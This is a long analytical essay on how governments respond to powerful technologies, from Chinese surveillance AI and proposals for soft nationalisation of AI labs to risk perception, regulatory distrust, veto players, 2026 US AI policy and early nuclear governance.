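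The researchers first looked at whether unrest led officials to buy the technology. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both, so the researchers also estimated the effect using unrest predicted from the weather. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder help predict whether unrest breaks out locally, and they are unlikely to affect police purchases except through unrest. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

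Testing whether the purchases reduced unrest was harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how strongly weather that favours unrest affected it in places with different stocks of police AI. A stock one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. When they measured AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was half or more. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies had bought.

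This result is less certain than the one on purchases. Two of the four versions of the basic estimate are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The police forces also did not get the AI at random, so something else about them could explain part of the effect.

A government that feared unrest also encouraged an advanced technology by buying it. Within two years of its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers, and the firm became about three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

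Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main source of the country's AI innovation. The technology they studied, facial recognition, also favours one side to an unusual degree, because it is most useful to whoever has the cameras and identity records. A general-purpose model, by contrast, can help protest organisers as well as the police.

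Demand for surveillance AI extends beyond China. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI and to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. In an earlier version, Beraja and colleagues found no such bias in AI imports from the United States or in China's exports of other advanced technologies, so a general preference for Chinese technology doesn't explain the pattern. Cost is part of the appeal. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, which also occurs outside authoritarian countries.

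*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the argument much further. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats too many people risks a revolt. If AI did most of the work, the state could live on taxes from AI profits. If AI also ran surveillance and weapons, far fewer people would be able to refuse orders.

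The closest existing comparison they draw is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, hardly tax their citizens, and so can listen to them less. They also expect competition between states to speed up the adoption of AI, so that even a government that doesn't want to stop depending on its citizens would feel pressure to adopt it.

If they are right, rulers who fear losing office have more reason to want advanced AI than to block it. But this is a forecast, and rentier states are only partial evidence for it, because they still depend on human soldiers and officials. It's also unclear whether rulers would benefit. Kulveit and colleagues think that politicians as well as citizens could lose control of important decisions. And if private companies own the AI, a state that lives on their taxes would depend on a few firms instead of millions of people, which would give it a strong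 reason to bring those firms under control.

### Control without ownership

The argument for soft nationalisation is that the United States government will want more say over private American companies as their models improve. This is because these companies build the leading models, the models will affect the military balance, and Washington has long treated technological superiority as a security need.

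Full ownership would be a poor way for a government to gain control of AI. It would end the competition that helped produce the American lead, and several of the developers are closely tied to much larger businesses that the government could hardly afford to buy. Officials have cheaper options. They can station staff inside a company, require security clearances for its researchers, require government approval for large training runs, or take a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions. They can add these measures one at a time, after each alarm, and keep full ownership as a last resort.

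Almost any policy can seem to confirm this argument. Governments inspect slaughterhouses and buy office software, but these activities are not usually considered nationalisation. A measure is good evidence of takeover only if it lets officials overrule a company on something the company cares about.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) puts decision rights at the centre in much the same way. It describes three stages that would come before a formal seizure:

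- **Visibility.** Companies report on their models, large computing clusters and accidents, and officials test the models.
- **Conditional permission.** The government gains access to training runs and a say over risky releases, and it can limit who uses a model.
- **Operational integration.** Companies build classified systems, the armed forces and intelligence agencies depend on them, and the state directs some of their computing capacity.

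By June 2026 the United States had partly entered the first stage, with a voluntary scheme for pre-release access. The Cairo Review lists four triggers that could move it to the third stage or beyond: a model that crosses a recognised danger line, for example by making biological engineering much easier; a major advance that officials learn about too late; military dependence on frontier models; and a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough. Without a sudden jump in what AI can do, the most likely outcome is something like the defence industry, where companies remain private but the government has priority in a crisis.

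None of the four American triggers is a threat to the people in office. Beijing's triggers include war, dependence on private firms while American AI pulls ahead, and loss of control over computing power. They also include an indispensable company that resists state guidance and a flow of politically sensitive information that regulators can't contain. The two governments could therefore respond in the same way out of different fears. The Cairo Review predicts that formal seizure would come late in China too, because Beijing already has many other ways to steer a company.

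### Can a state take over a technology without ruining it?

A takeover may drive away the people who made the technology valuable. The Cairo Review raises this problem for China, where a nationalised AI company could fall behind despite privileged access to computing power if it lost its best researchers and answered mainly to bureaucrats. Chinese policy documents emphasise pay, movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests that officials take the danger seriously.

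Frieden and Silve's model can't settle whether states take over powerful technologies, because they assume that the invention already exists and that the elite can run it as efficiently as private producers can. They conclude that mobile innovations are more tempting to take over, since an innovation that the elite owns can't leave. This conclusion depends on their assumptions, because the engineers who would have built the next version can still leave after a takeover.

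The objection is much stronger against ownership than against looser control. Japan's government left industry to private families, and the country still industrialised fast. The Chinese facial-recognition companies stayed independent, took police contracts and produced more software than before. However, those companies were willing suppliers, so their success is a poor guide to what happens when a state orders developers to do something they object to.

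Looser control also has drawbacks. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington can delay or restrict access to American models at its own discretion, customers abroad will have more reason to choose open Chinese ones. Fear of a rival may therefore lead a government both to seek control of a technology and to hesitate to use that control.

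## The view that governments respond to danger and public distrust

Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten US drug law was in trouble when the story reached American newspapers in the summer of 1962. Congress passed the bill that October, requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Congress acted after a drug had hurt people and alarmed voters, even though drug makers threatened no one's hold on office and no foreign rival had a stake in the matter.

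Politicians who respond to angry voters want to keep their seats, so this too could count as fear of losing power. But the technology itself does not strengthen their challengers, whereas the Habsburg court expected factories to produce revolutionaries. These politicians can remove the threat by making the product safer, which would not help a ruler who fears a new class of industrialists.

### Dread and the unknown

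If officials responded only to danger, the deadliest technologies would face the strictest rules. But voters don't rank dangers by how many people they kill, as the psychologist Paul Slovic explained in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Slovic and colleagues had asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. The table gives some of the ranks.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Risk experts |
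|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Other electric power | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' judgments roughly followed the number of deaths per year. To find out what non-experts were responding to, the researchers had people rate hazards on numbered scales for qualities such as how voluntary, new or controllable the risk was. The largest version used 18 scales and 81 hazards. Many of the scales moved together, so the researchers could use a statistical method called factor analysis to replace most of them with two scores.

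A hazard scores high on "dread" if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfairly distributed. It scores high on "unknown" if they see it as new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, and genetic technology was near the top on "unknown". Cars kill far more people, but drivers feel in control and crashes are familiar. The dread score mattered most for politics, because the higher it was, the more people wanted strict regulation.

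The groups were small, and the averages don't show that people within each group disagreed a lot. It would also be wrong to treat the public's ranking as a mistake, because someone can know that nuclear power kills few people in a normal year and still worry about a rare disaster that nobody near the plant agreed to risk.

Fear can also grow or fade after an event. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large economic effects. In their framework, people respond both to the harm an event does and to what it seems to reveal. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but many Americans took it as a sign that the industry didn't understand its reactors.

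### Wanting control from a state one distrusts

People in countries with corrupt governments often want more government control, even though demanding strict regulation would seem to require some faith in regulators. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) offers an explanation that does not depend on anyone fearing the loss of office.

In the model, families raise children to be civic or uncivic. Each person can do routine work, which adds nothing to output, or start a business worth between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2. Civic entrepreneurs harm nobody, but uncivic ones pollute or cheat, causing damage e. Because e is greater than 1, the damage always exceeds the value of the business.

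Voters then decide whether businesses need an official's permission. The officials come from the same population as everyone else and can't tell good applicants from bad. Civic officials turn everyone away, while uncivic officials sell permits for 1/2, the price that earns them the most. Civic entrepreneurs refuse to pay, so only uncivic entrepreneurs productive enough to afford the bribe open businesses.

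If c is the share of civic people, and we ignore a tiny productivity bonus that the model gives them, output minus damage is:

- without control: 1/2 − (1 − c)e
- with control: ½(1 − c)²(3/4 − e)

The table shows the results for e = 1.5.

| Share of civic people | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 63% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 0% | −1.00 | −0.38 |

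Voters choose control when fewer than about 63% of people are civic. In the bottom row, every official is corrupt and every business that opens does harm. Control still cuts the loss by more than half, because having to pay a bribe keeps out the less productive businesses. A complete ban would bring the loss to zero, so these voters want even more control than they have, even though they know corrupt officials would enforce it.

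Control also affects how families raise their children. The small bonus makes being civic slightly more rewarding when there is no control. Under control, only uncivic people can open businesses or collect bribes, which is worth ⅜(1 − c) to each of them on average, so parents who expect a corrupt society raise their children to be uncivic. This leaves two stable outcomes: everyone is civic and nobody wants control, or nobody is civic and everybody wants it. The first outcome requires the bonus, though it can be tiny, but Aghion and colleagues also get two stable outcomes from a version in which civic people gain by cooperating.

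They compared the model with data from up to 57 countries. They measured distrust as the share of people who told the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, that one can't be too careful in dealing with others, and regulation as the number of steps needed to open a business legally in 1999. Distrust accounts for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps (R² = 0.32). After adjusting for income, schooling and population, a country with ten percentage points more distrust has about 15% more steps. The link between distrust and rules on hiring and firing is much weaker (R² = 0.11), and Finland, Norway and Sweden are exceptions, with high trust and rigid rules.

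Comparisons within countries show similar but small differences. People who distrusted companies rated competition 0.4 points more harmful on a ten-point scale. Those who distrusted civil servants wanted the government to take responsibility about as much as others did. In former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were three percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy.

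It's hard to tell whether distrust leads to regulation or regulation leads to distrust. Aghion and colleagues considered using the origin of a country's legal system to isolate the effect of regulation, but colonisers may have brought their attitudes with their laws. The correlation between distrust and regulation also disappears among poor countries. And the sample includes China and Vietnam, where voters don't decide how many permits a business needs, so the model's mechanism can't explain regulation there.

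Simeon Djankov and colleagues, who compiled the count of steps, offered a less flattering explanation of the same data. In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), they argued that heavy entry rules mainly benefit politicians and officials, partly through bribes. Both explanations involve corrupt officials, so the correlation can't show whether the rules exist to protect the public or to extort money from it.

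The evidence that government control itself causes distrust is weaker. It comes from the end of communism, which the model treats as a move from a near-total ban on business to permits that officials sell. Distrust of civil servants then rose 12.5 percentage points more in former communist countries than in the rich democracies used for comparison. Distrust of other people rose only 2.5 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. Control was falling in these countries, so the comparison doesn't directly test what happens when a government increases it.

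The study covers rules for ordinary businesses, but its reasoning may apply more strongly to a new technology, because outsiders have more trouble telling a careful developer from a reckless one.

### Precaution and the cost of waiting

Officials often have to decide how to handle a new technology before it has hurt anyone. The precautionary principle is a rule for making such decisions. Under the version that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version, which a group of scientists and activists agreed on at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

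The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because acting and waiting both carry risks and the principle would forbid both. In his view, it seems to give guidance only because people notice the risks of a new technology and overlook the risks of doing without it.

An official can be too cautious without any wish for power. Suppose a drug has a one-in-ten chance of killing 1,000 people before doctors notice, and otherwise saves 500 people a year. Approving it now would kill 100 people on average. A two-year trial that settles the question would lead to 900 deaths on average, because there is a nine-in-ten chance that the drug works and that 1,000 people die waiting for it. But an official may still prefer the trial, because anyone who approves a deadly drug will face its victims' families, while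 the families of those who died waiting may never know that the drug would have helped.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It holds that officials should guard against the worst outcome when nobody can reliably estimate the odds, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and avoiding it means giving up little that people care about. Delaying a new sedative could easily meet the last condition because doctors have others, but delaying the first treatment for a cancer would not. Much of the disagreement about advanced AI is over this condition, because people who expect major medical advances or fear a foreign rival think waiting would mean giving up a great deal.

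### What the public wants from AI regulation

Americans' views on AI look much like the paradox in *Regulation and Distrust*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Yet in March, 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

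Demand for the government to do more about AI crosses party lines and includes people who use AI a lot. In the summer survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% said the government had done too little and 8% said it had done too much. Among Republicans, 58% said it had done too little, as did 63% of heavy users.

Democrats still seem to favor regulation even though they have lost confidence in the government. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. But 80% of Democrats told Annenberg that the government had done too little. Under the model, the reason would be that they distrust business even more. A simpler explanation,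 which removes the paradox, is that they expect this government to be too lax.

People's choice of regulator suggests that they distrust both government and industry. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025. Asked to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts from outside both, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies.

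How far people want to go is less clear. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of respondents favoured an immediate pause until developers prove the technology is safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In a European survey that HTN reported, 80% favoured careful regulation and 15% favoured development without restrictions. Few people would choose no restrictions at all, so a question like that probably overstates the demand for strict restrictions.

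Policy doesn't always follow majority opinion. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October poll in which about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Loss of control is one reason people dread a hazard. President Trump nevertheless resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. He may have been able to do so partly because most voters care more about other things. In a Navigator poll, 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

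### Irradiated food and typewriters

The best tests of this view are technologies that frighten people but threaten no ruler, and technologies that threaten rulers but frighten nobody else.

Food irradiation frightens people but doesn't threaten any government's hold on power. It uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects, and it doesn't make the food radioactive. An expert committee of the World Health Organization and two other international bodies concluded in 1980 that it was safe up to a high dose. Yet the European Union's common list of foods that producers may irradiate has only one entry, for dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings. Public dread of radiation can explain this caution, but a theory about insecure rulers can't. Governments' long tolerance of cigarettes also suggests that public fear predicts regulation better than the number of deaths does.

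Communist Romania regulated typewriters even though they hadn't hurt anyone and the public wasn't afraid of them. Typewriters could produce leaflets, so a 1983 decree required owners to register their machines with the police and supply samples of the type, which helped the police trace who had written a leaflet. Similarly, the rulers who refused railways in Vienna and St Petersburg spoke of revolution and restlessness rather than accidents.

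Weapons are also hard to explain on this view. Nuclear weapons scored near the top for dread, yet the states that have them keep them. This doesn't settle the matter, because citizens may fear a foreign enemy more than their own country's bombs. But in a Quinnipiac poll, Americans opposed, by 51% to 36%, letting the military use AI to select targets. A government that only followed public fear would restrict its own forces as well as private companies.

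Officials who want to protect their power can also use public fear as cover. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South had moral reasons for supporting laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Their sincere support made the laws respectable, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors.

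Romania's government needed no such pretext, but an elected government usually does, and it can find one only where the public is already afraid. Public fear would then still influence which technologies a government restricts and when, even if its real motive was power. The remedy that officials will accept makes their motive easier to see. An independent safety inspector, much like the experts Navigator's respondents preferred, should satisfy officials who worry about accidents, but would not satisfy those who want to overrule the developer themselves.

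## The view that governments are too slow or divided to resist

A government can resist or take over a technology only if officials notice it, agree on what to do and then do it. Officials often fail at one of these steps. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that tried out a fraud-detection system. The system flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the flags.

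The best argument for this view is that governments never respond to most inventions. Historians write about the viceroy who dismantled a railway, and much less about the thousands of machines and chemicals that reached the market before any official had a view on them. Anyone who judges governments by their famous bans will overestimate how hostile they are to new technology. Inertia is also the simplest explanation for why a government passed no law, since it doesn't assume that officials secretly feared revolution or had a plan for control.

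If an old rule already covers a new product, officials can hold the product back by changing nothing, and this inertia can look like hostility. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects this to happen to medicines designed with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European approval systems, and that a surge of new candidates could overwhelm both.

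### Too early to know, too late to change

The best-known explanation for late responses is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

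Officials know little about a technology's effects at first because those effects depend on how people end up using it. Later, officials have less control because companies, workers and customers have come to depend on the technology and will fight to keep it. The problem is made worse because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the benefits of an innovation tend to come early and go to particular people, while the harms tend to come late and fall on everyone. An inventor can therefore show that people want a product before anyone can show that it has harmed someone.

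Governments can control a technology's harms even after it is in wide use. Scientists worked out how exhaust fumes turn into smog only in the 1950s, when millions of cars were already on the road, but governments eventually made manufacturers clean up their engines. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that rich democracies have brought many dangers under control this way. Supporters of regulation often lost the first fights and won later ones, as the harm grew and cleaner methods proved affordable.

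Late control works best when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. It is harder when the harm depends on how people behave or when one name covers many different things, and both are true of artificial intelligence. A rule aimed at "AI" may restrict harmless software and miss a dangerous system that works slightly differently.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think later writers have neglected. One is to keep several options open so that a society never depends on a single technology. Another is to prefer many small units to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has developed in nearly the opposite way, with a few companies training models in enormous data centres.

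Governments can also keep their options open by passing mild laws that help them learn. According to Amodei, this is why Anthropic and many safety advocates at first asked for little more than transparency laws, limits on chip exports and data on jobs. In 2023 and 2024 they couldn't say exactly what form the dangers would take, and most policymakers saw no reason to act. Stricter rules would have bound Anthropic, which Amodei runs, so his claim that nothing stronger was possible deserves some suspicion.

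### Three bodies and one law

Officials who know what they want may still be unable to get it. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows and as their views move further apart. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are all veto players, although two-thirds of each chamber can override the president's veto.

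*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) assumes that each player prefers the option closer to its ideal. Suppose AI policy is measured on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a total ban). Current policy is at 0, and someone proposes a law at 5.

| Body | Ideal strictness | Distance from no rules | Distance from the proposed law | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 6 | 6 | 1 | Accepts |
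| Senate | 5 | 5 | 0 | Accepts |
| President | 2 | 2 | 3 | Refuses |

The law fails even though all three want some rules. The president will accept only a law below 4, so nothing stricter can pass. A fourth body with an ideal of 4 would change nothing, because it would accept every law that the president accepts. But one with an ideal of 0, such as a committee whose chair opposes all regulation, would block every law.

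Veto players protect whatever law already exists, whether it is strict or lax. If a country started with a total ban, they would make the ban hard to lift. Divided government therefore helps a new technology only where no law yet covers it.

Europe offers some evidence that the number of veto players matters. Until the mid-1980s, any member government could block a common law. Tsebelis recounts that after the Single European Act let large majorities decide many questions, the member states passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. Their enthusiasm for the single market probably helped too, since they had agreed to give up their vetoes.

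The US Congress had a similar problem with AI in 2026. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Talks between the parties in the Senate stalled later that month (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The only measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the November elections was one on electricity costs, which *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States 2026) called "relatively toothless". Committees were also fighting over which should lead, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal 2026).

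These failures are better evidence of division than of slowness. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus to President Trump's opposition to regulation. A president who refuses new rules so that an industry can grow is deliberately encouraging the technology.

Other parts of the state can also act when the legislature is divided. Tsebelis argues that courts and agencies gain freedom when lawmakers disagree, because lawmakers then can't agree to overrule them. The US Supreme Court, for example, ordered the desegregation of schools when Congress had not. Similarly, in December 2026 the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. At the time, Congress was still discussing three bills that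 would let the government block dangerous models.

### Rules that suit the regulated

Regulatory capture means that the firms a government is supposed to regulate shape the rules for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is normal. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since 1938.

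A firm may want no rules, or rules that keep out competitors. Veto players make it much easier to block rules than to pass them. In the example, AI companies can stop the law by persuading only the president, but they need all three bodies to pass a law of their own. Capture in a divided system should therefore usually lead to delay.

Regulatory capture is hard to tell from honest advice. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block unsafe ones, much as it does with aircraft. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, mocked the idea as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Such tests would cost an established company relatively little and might discourage a newcomer. But they would also bind Anthropic, and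 the proposal exempts models trained with less computing power. A firm's support for regulation is weak evidence of capture unless the rules cost it less than they cost its rivals.

### Why nobody seemed to mind in 2021

In December 2021 Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, asked why governments seemed unconcerned that several companies were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. A company with a strong lead in AGI might be able to hack weapons systems or dominate much of the economy. Gooen reasoned that officials would surely react if a company announced that it was building a private nuclear arsenal. The idea was not obscure, since a bestselling book had set out the dangers in 2014 and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had talked about them.

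Gooen and the people who replied online came up with three main answers:

- Officials did not believe the companies, and took talk of AGI for marketing.
- Governments were incompetent. One commenter pointed to how little they were doing to prepare for future pandemics, a danger they already understood.
- AGI would arrive gradually, so no company would gain a decisive advantage.

Others suggested governments were busy with Covid, were watching in secret, or looked forward to taxing a large new industry. The tax explanation fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of secure rulers, who would rather tax a new industry than block it. In reply to the first answer, Gooen said many longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, believed the companies might have a real chance of success within 10 to 50 years. Gooen also thought official indifference could end quickly, particularly in the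 United States.

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2025 that governments care intensely about national security and will want control of AGI once they see it as a route to power. Security officials would probably understand this before elected politicians did. They could begin by visiting AI companies informally, and existing laws on military technology would probably let them go further without waiting for Congress. Herd left open whether governments would act in time to stop AGI from spreading, and whether their control would be a good thing. Government control could mean fewer reckless projects, but also a more hostile race between countries and dangerous power in a few hands.

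Disbelief no longer explains what the US government does, though it may well explain what it did in 2021. Officials who set deadlines for safety audits do not think frontier AI is just marketing. Amodei credits the change largely to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities made the danger to banks and infrastructure hard to deny.

General incompetence also fails as an explanation, because the White House acted while Congress was stuck. Division between the branches explains that difference better. Gradual arrival has held up better as a forecast, since the models improved in visible steps and several companies stayed in the race. But gradual arrival was supposed to explain why governments could stay calm, and the US government intervened anyway. Herd was right about the direction of US policy and about how much the executive could do without a new law. Public evidence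 cannot show whether officials were also watching in secret in 2021.

### How slowness could end in harshness

Governments that are slow to respond to a technology may eventually regulate it harshly. In *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". The company had an obvious interest in gentle rules, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

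Mild measures take time to prepare, because a government needs inspectors, reliable tests and reports of past accidents before it can pick out the one dangerous model and leave the others alone. If it has none of these when a crisis comes, it can still order everyone to stop.

Veto players provide another reason, because an early law can limit how strict a later one can be. Suppose an accident makes all three bodies in the example want rules three points stricter, so that their ideals are now 9, 8 and 5. If there are still no rules, the House can propose a law at 9. The president will sign it, because 9 is only four points from the president's ideal and having no rules is five points away. But if the three had agreed on a law at 3 before the accident, the president would be only two points from the existing law and would refuse anything above 7. The early law has this effect only if the House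 or the Senate can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the president made the offer, the result would be 5 with or without the early law.

Studies of American policy support the idea that delay leads to sudden change. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) describes how Congress made only two very minor changes to Social Security, the public pension system, between 1939 and 1950, despite appeals from two presidents and 54 bills in 1941 alone. Congress then raised benefits by 77% at once.

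To see whether this pattern was general, they measured the kurtosis of yearly changes in several kinds of government activity. Kurtosis is high when most changes are tiny and a few are huge, and it equals 3 for an ordinary bell curve. It was 23.8 for the number of laws passed on a topic but 9.8 for executive orders, which a president can issue alone. This fits the theory that change is more abrupt where more people must agree. Congressional hearings do not fit the theory, because they are easier to hold than laws are to pass, yet their kurtosis was higher, at about 29.

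New leaders don't seem to cause the jumps, at least in spending. *Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) looked at the most extreme tenth of changes in US federal spending categories from 1947 to 2009. These made up 10.1% of changes in a president's first budget year and 10.0% in other years. Disaster relief had 26 of these extreme changes and Social Security had none, which suggests that events matter more than elections.

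But a sudden change need not be harsh. The Social Security jump was generous, and half of the extreme budget changes were increases. The claim that delay leads to harsh measures is therefore still a hypothesis. Collingridge's dilemma even implies the opposite, since a government that finds late control slow and costly may do very little. The outcome probably depends on whether officials have something simple to shut down. Closing a few data centres could take a day, while taking cars away from millions of voters would be nearly impossible.

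The hypothesis fits two American cases, the slow start on uranium that ended in a state monopoly and the abrupt AI orders of 2026. By September 2026 senators were also proposing an AI "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, though neither was close to a vote (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The hypothesis does not fit cars, because governments acted late and still chose emission limits over bans. It also fits American drug law poorly, because Congress tightened the law after thalidomide even though companies already had to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

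The fairest test would compare governments that face the same shock. The hypothesis is wrong if those with early, mild rules react as harshly as those with none. It is also wrong if governments that act late usually respond to a crisis with narrow measures, or if the harshest controls usually come when there is no crisis.

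## Do states block or take over? Evidence from nuclear technology

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms could split, and physicists soon saw that this might make a bomb possible. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern nuclear technology, recounts that Britain was the first to start a concerted bomb programme. The United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union followed, and no major government forbade the research.

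These governments had little in common politically, but none of them had much reason to fear that a bomb would help its opponents at home. The political replacement effect therefore predicts no blocking, and the absence of bans is little evidence for or against it. Nuclear technology is a better test of the takeover view, because it shows how a state that badly wants a technology treats the companies, citizens and allies who want it too.

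### From $6,000 to $2 billion

The American government started slowly. In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein warning that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, who ran the government's standards laboratory. The army and navy provided $6,000 on the committee's advice for physicists at Columbia University to buy graphite and uranium and test whether a chain reaction would work.

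For more than a year afterwards, physicists took the danger more seriously than officials did, and some withheld their own results. Glenn Seaborg and colleagues discovered plutonium in California in December 1940 and sent two letters about it to a physics journal, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to a book review in Inference (2021). The government had almost no system for keeping secrets before the 1940s and eventually improvised one, according to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data*.

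British work ended the American delay. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most easily, would be enough for a bomb. It thought the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. When Mark Oliphant, a committee member, flew to the United States that August, he learned that nobody had replied because Briggs had locked the committee's papers in a safe. Oliphant then lobbied American physicists in person. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort in October, two months before the United States entered the war. The army took charge in 1942 under General Leslie Groves, and by the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion. Britain, short of resources, paused its own programme and joined as a junior partner.

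The slow start fits the view that governments often fail to notice what matters. A committee that doubted the bomb had no reason to forbid or seize it. But the later monopoly is weak evidence that delay makes governments harsh. The state monopolised the bomb because it had built the plants, and it would probably have built them earlier if officials had believed the physicists sooner.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

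After the war, Congress had to decide who would control the nuclear program the army had built. The army backed a bill in October 1945 that gave officers a large role, and Senator Brien McMahon proposed an alternative with more civilian control in December. Both camps accepted that the state should be in charge but fought over which officials should run the program. The House passed a version of McMahon's bill by 265 votes to 79 in July 1946, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and President Harry Truman signed the final compromise on 1 August.

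The law created an Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. These were the main clauses that the U.S. Congress enacted:

| Section | What the state took | What it left to others |
|---|---|---|
| 4: plants | The Commission owned every plant that could make a bomb's worth of fissionable material (plutonium or enriched uranium) in a reasonable time | Companies could run the plants under contract; researchers could own smaller facilities |
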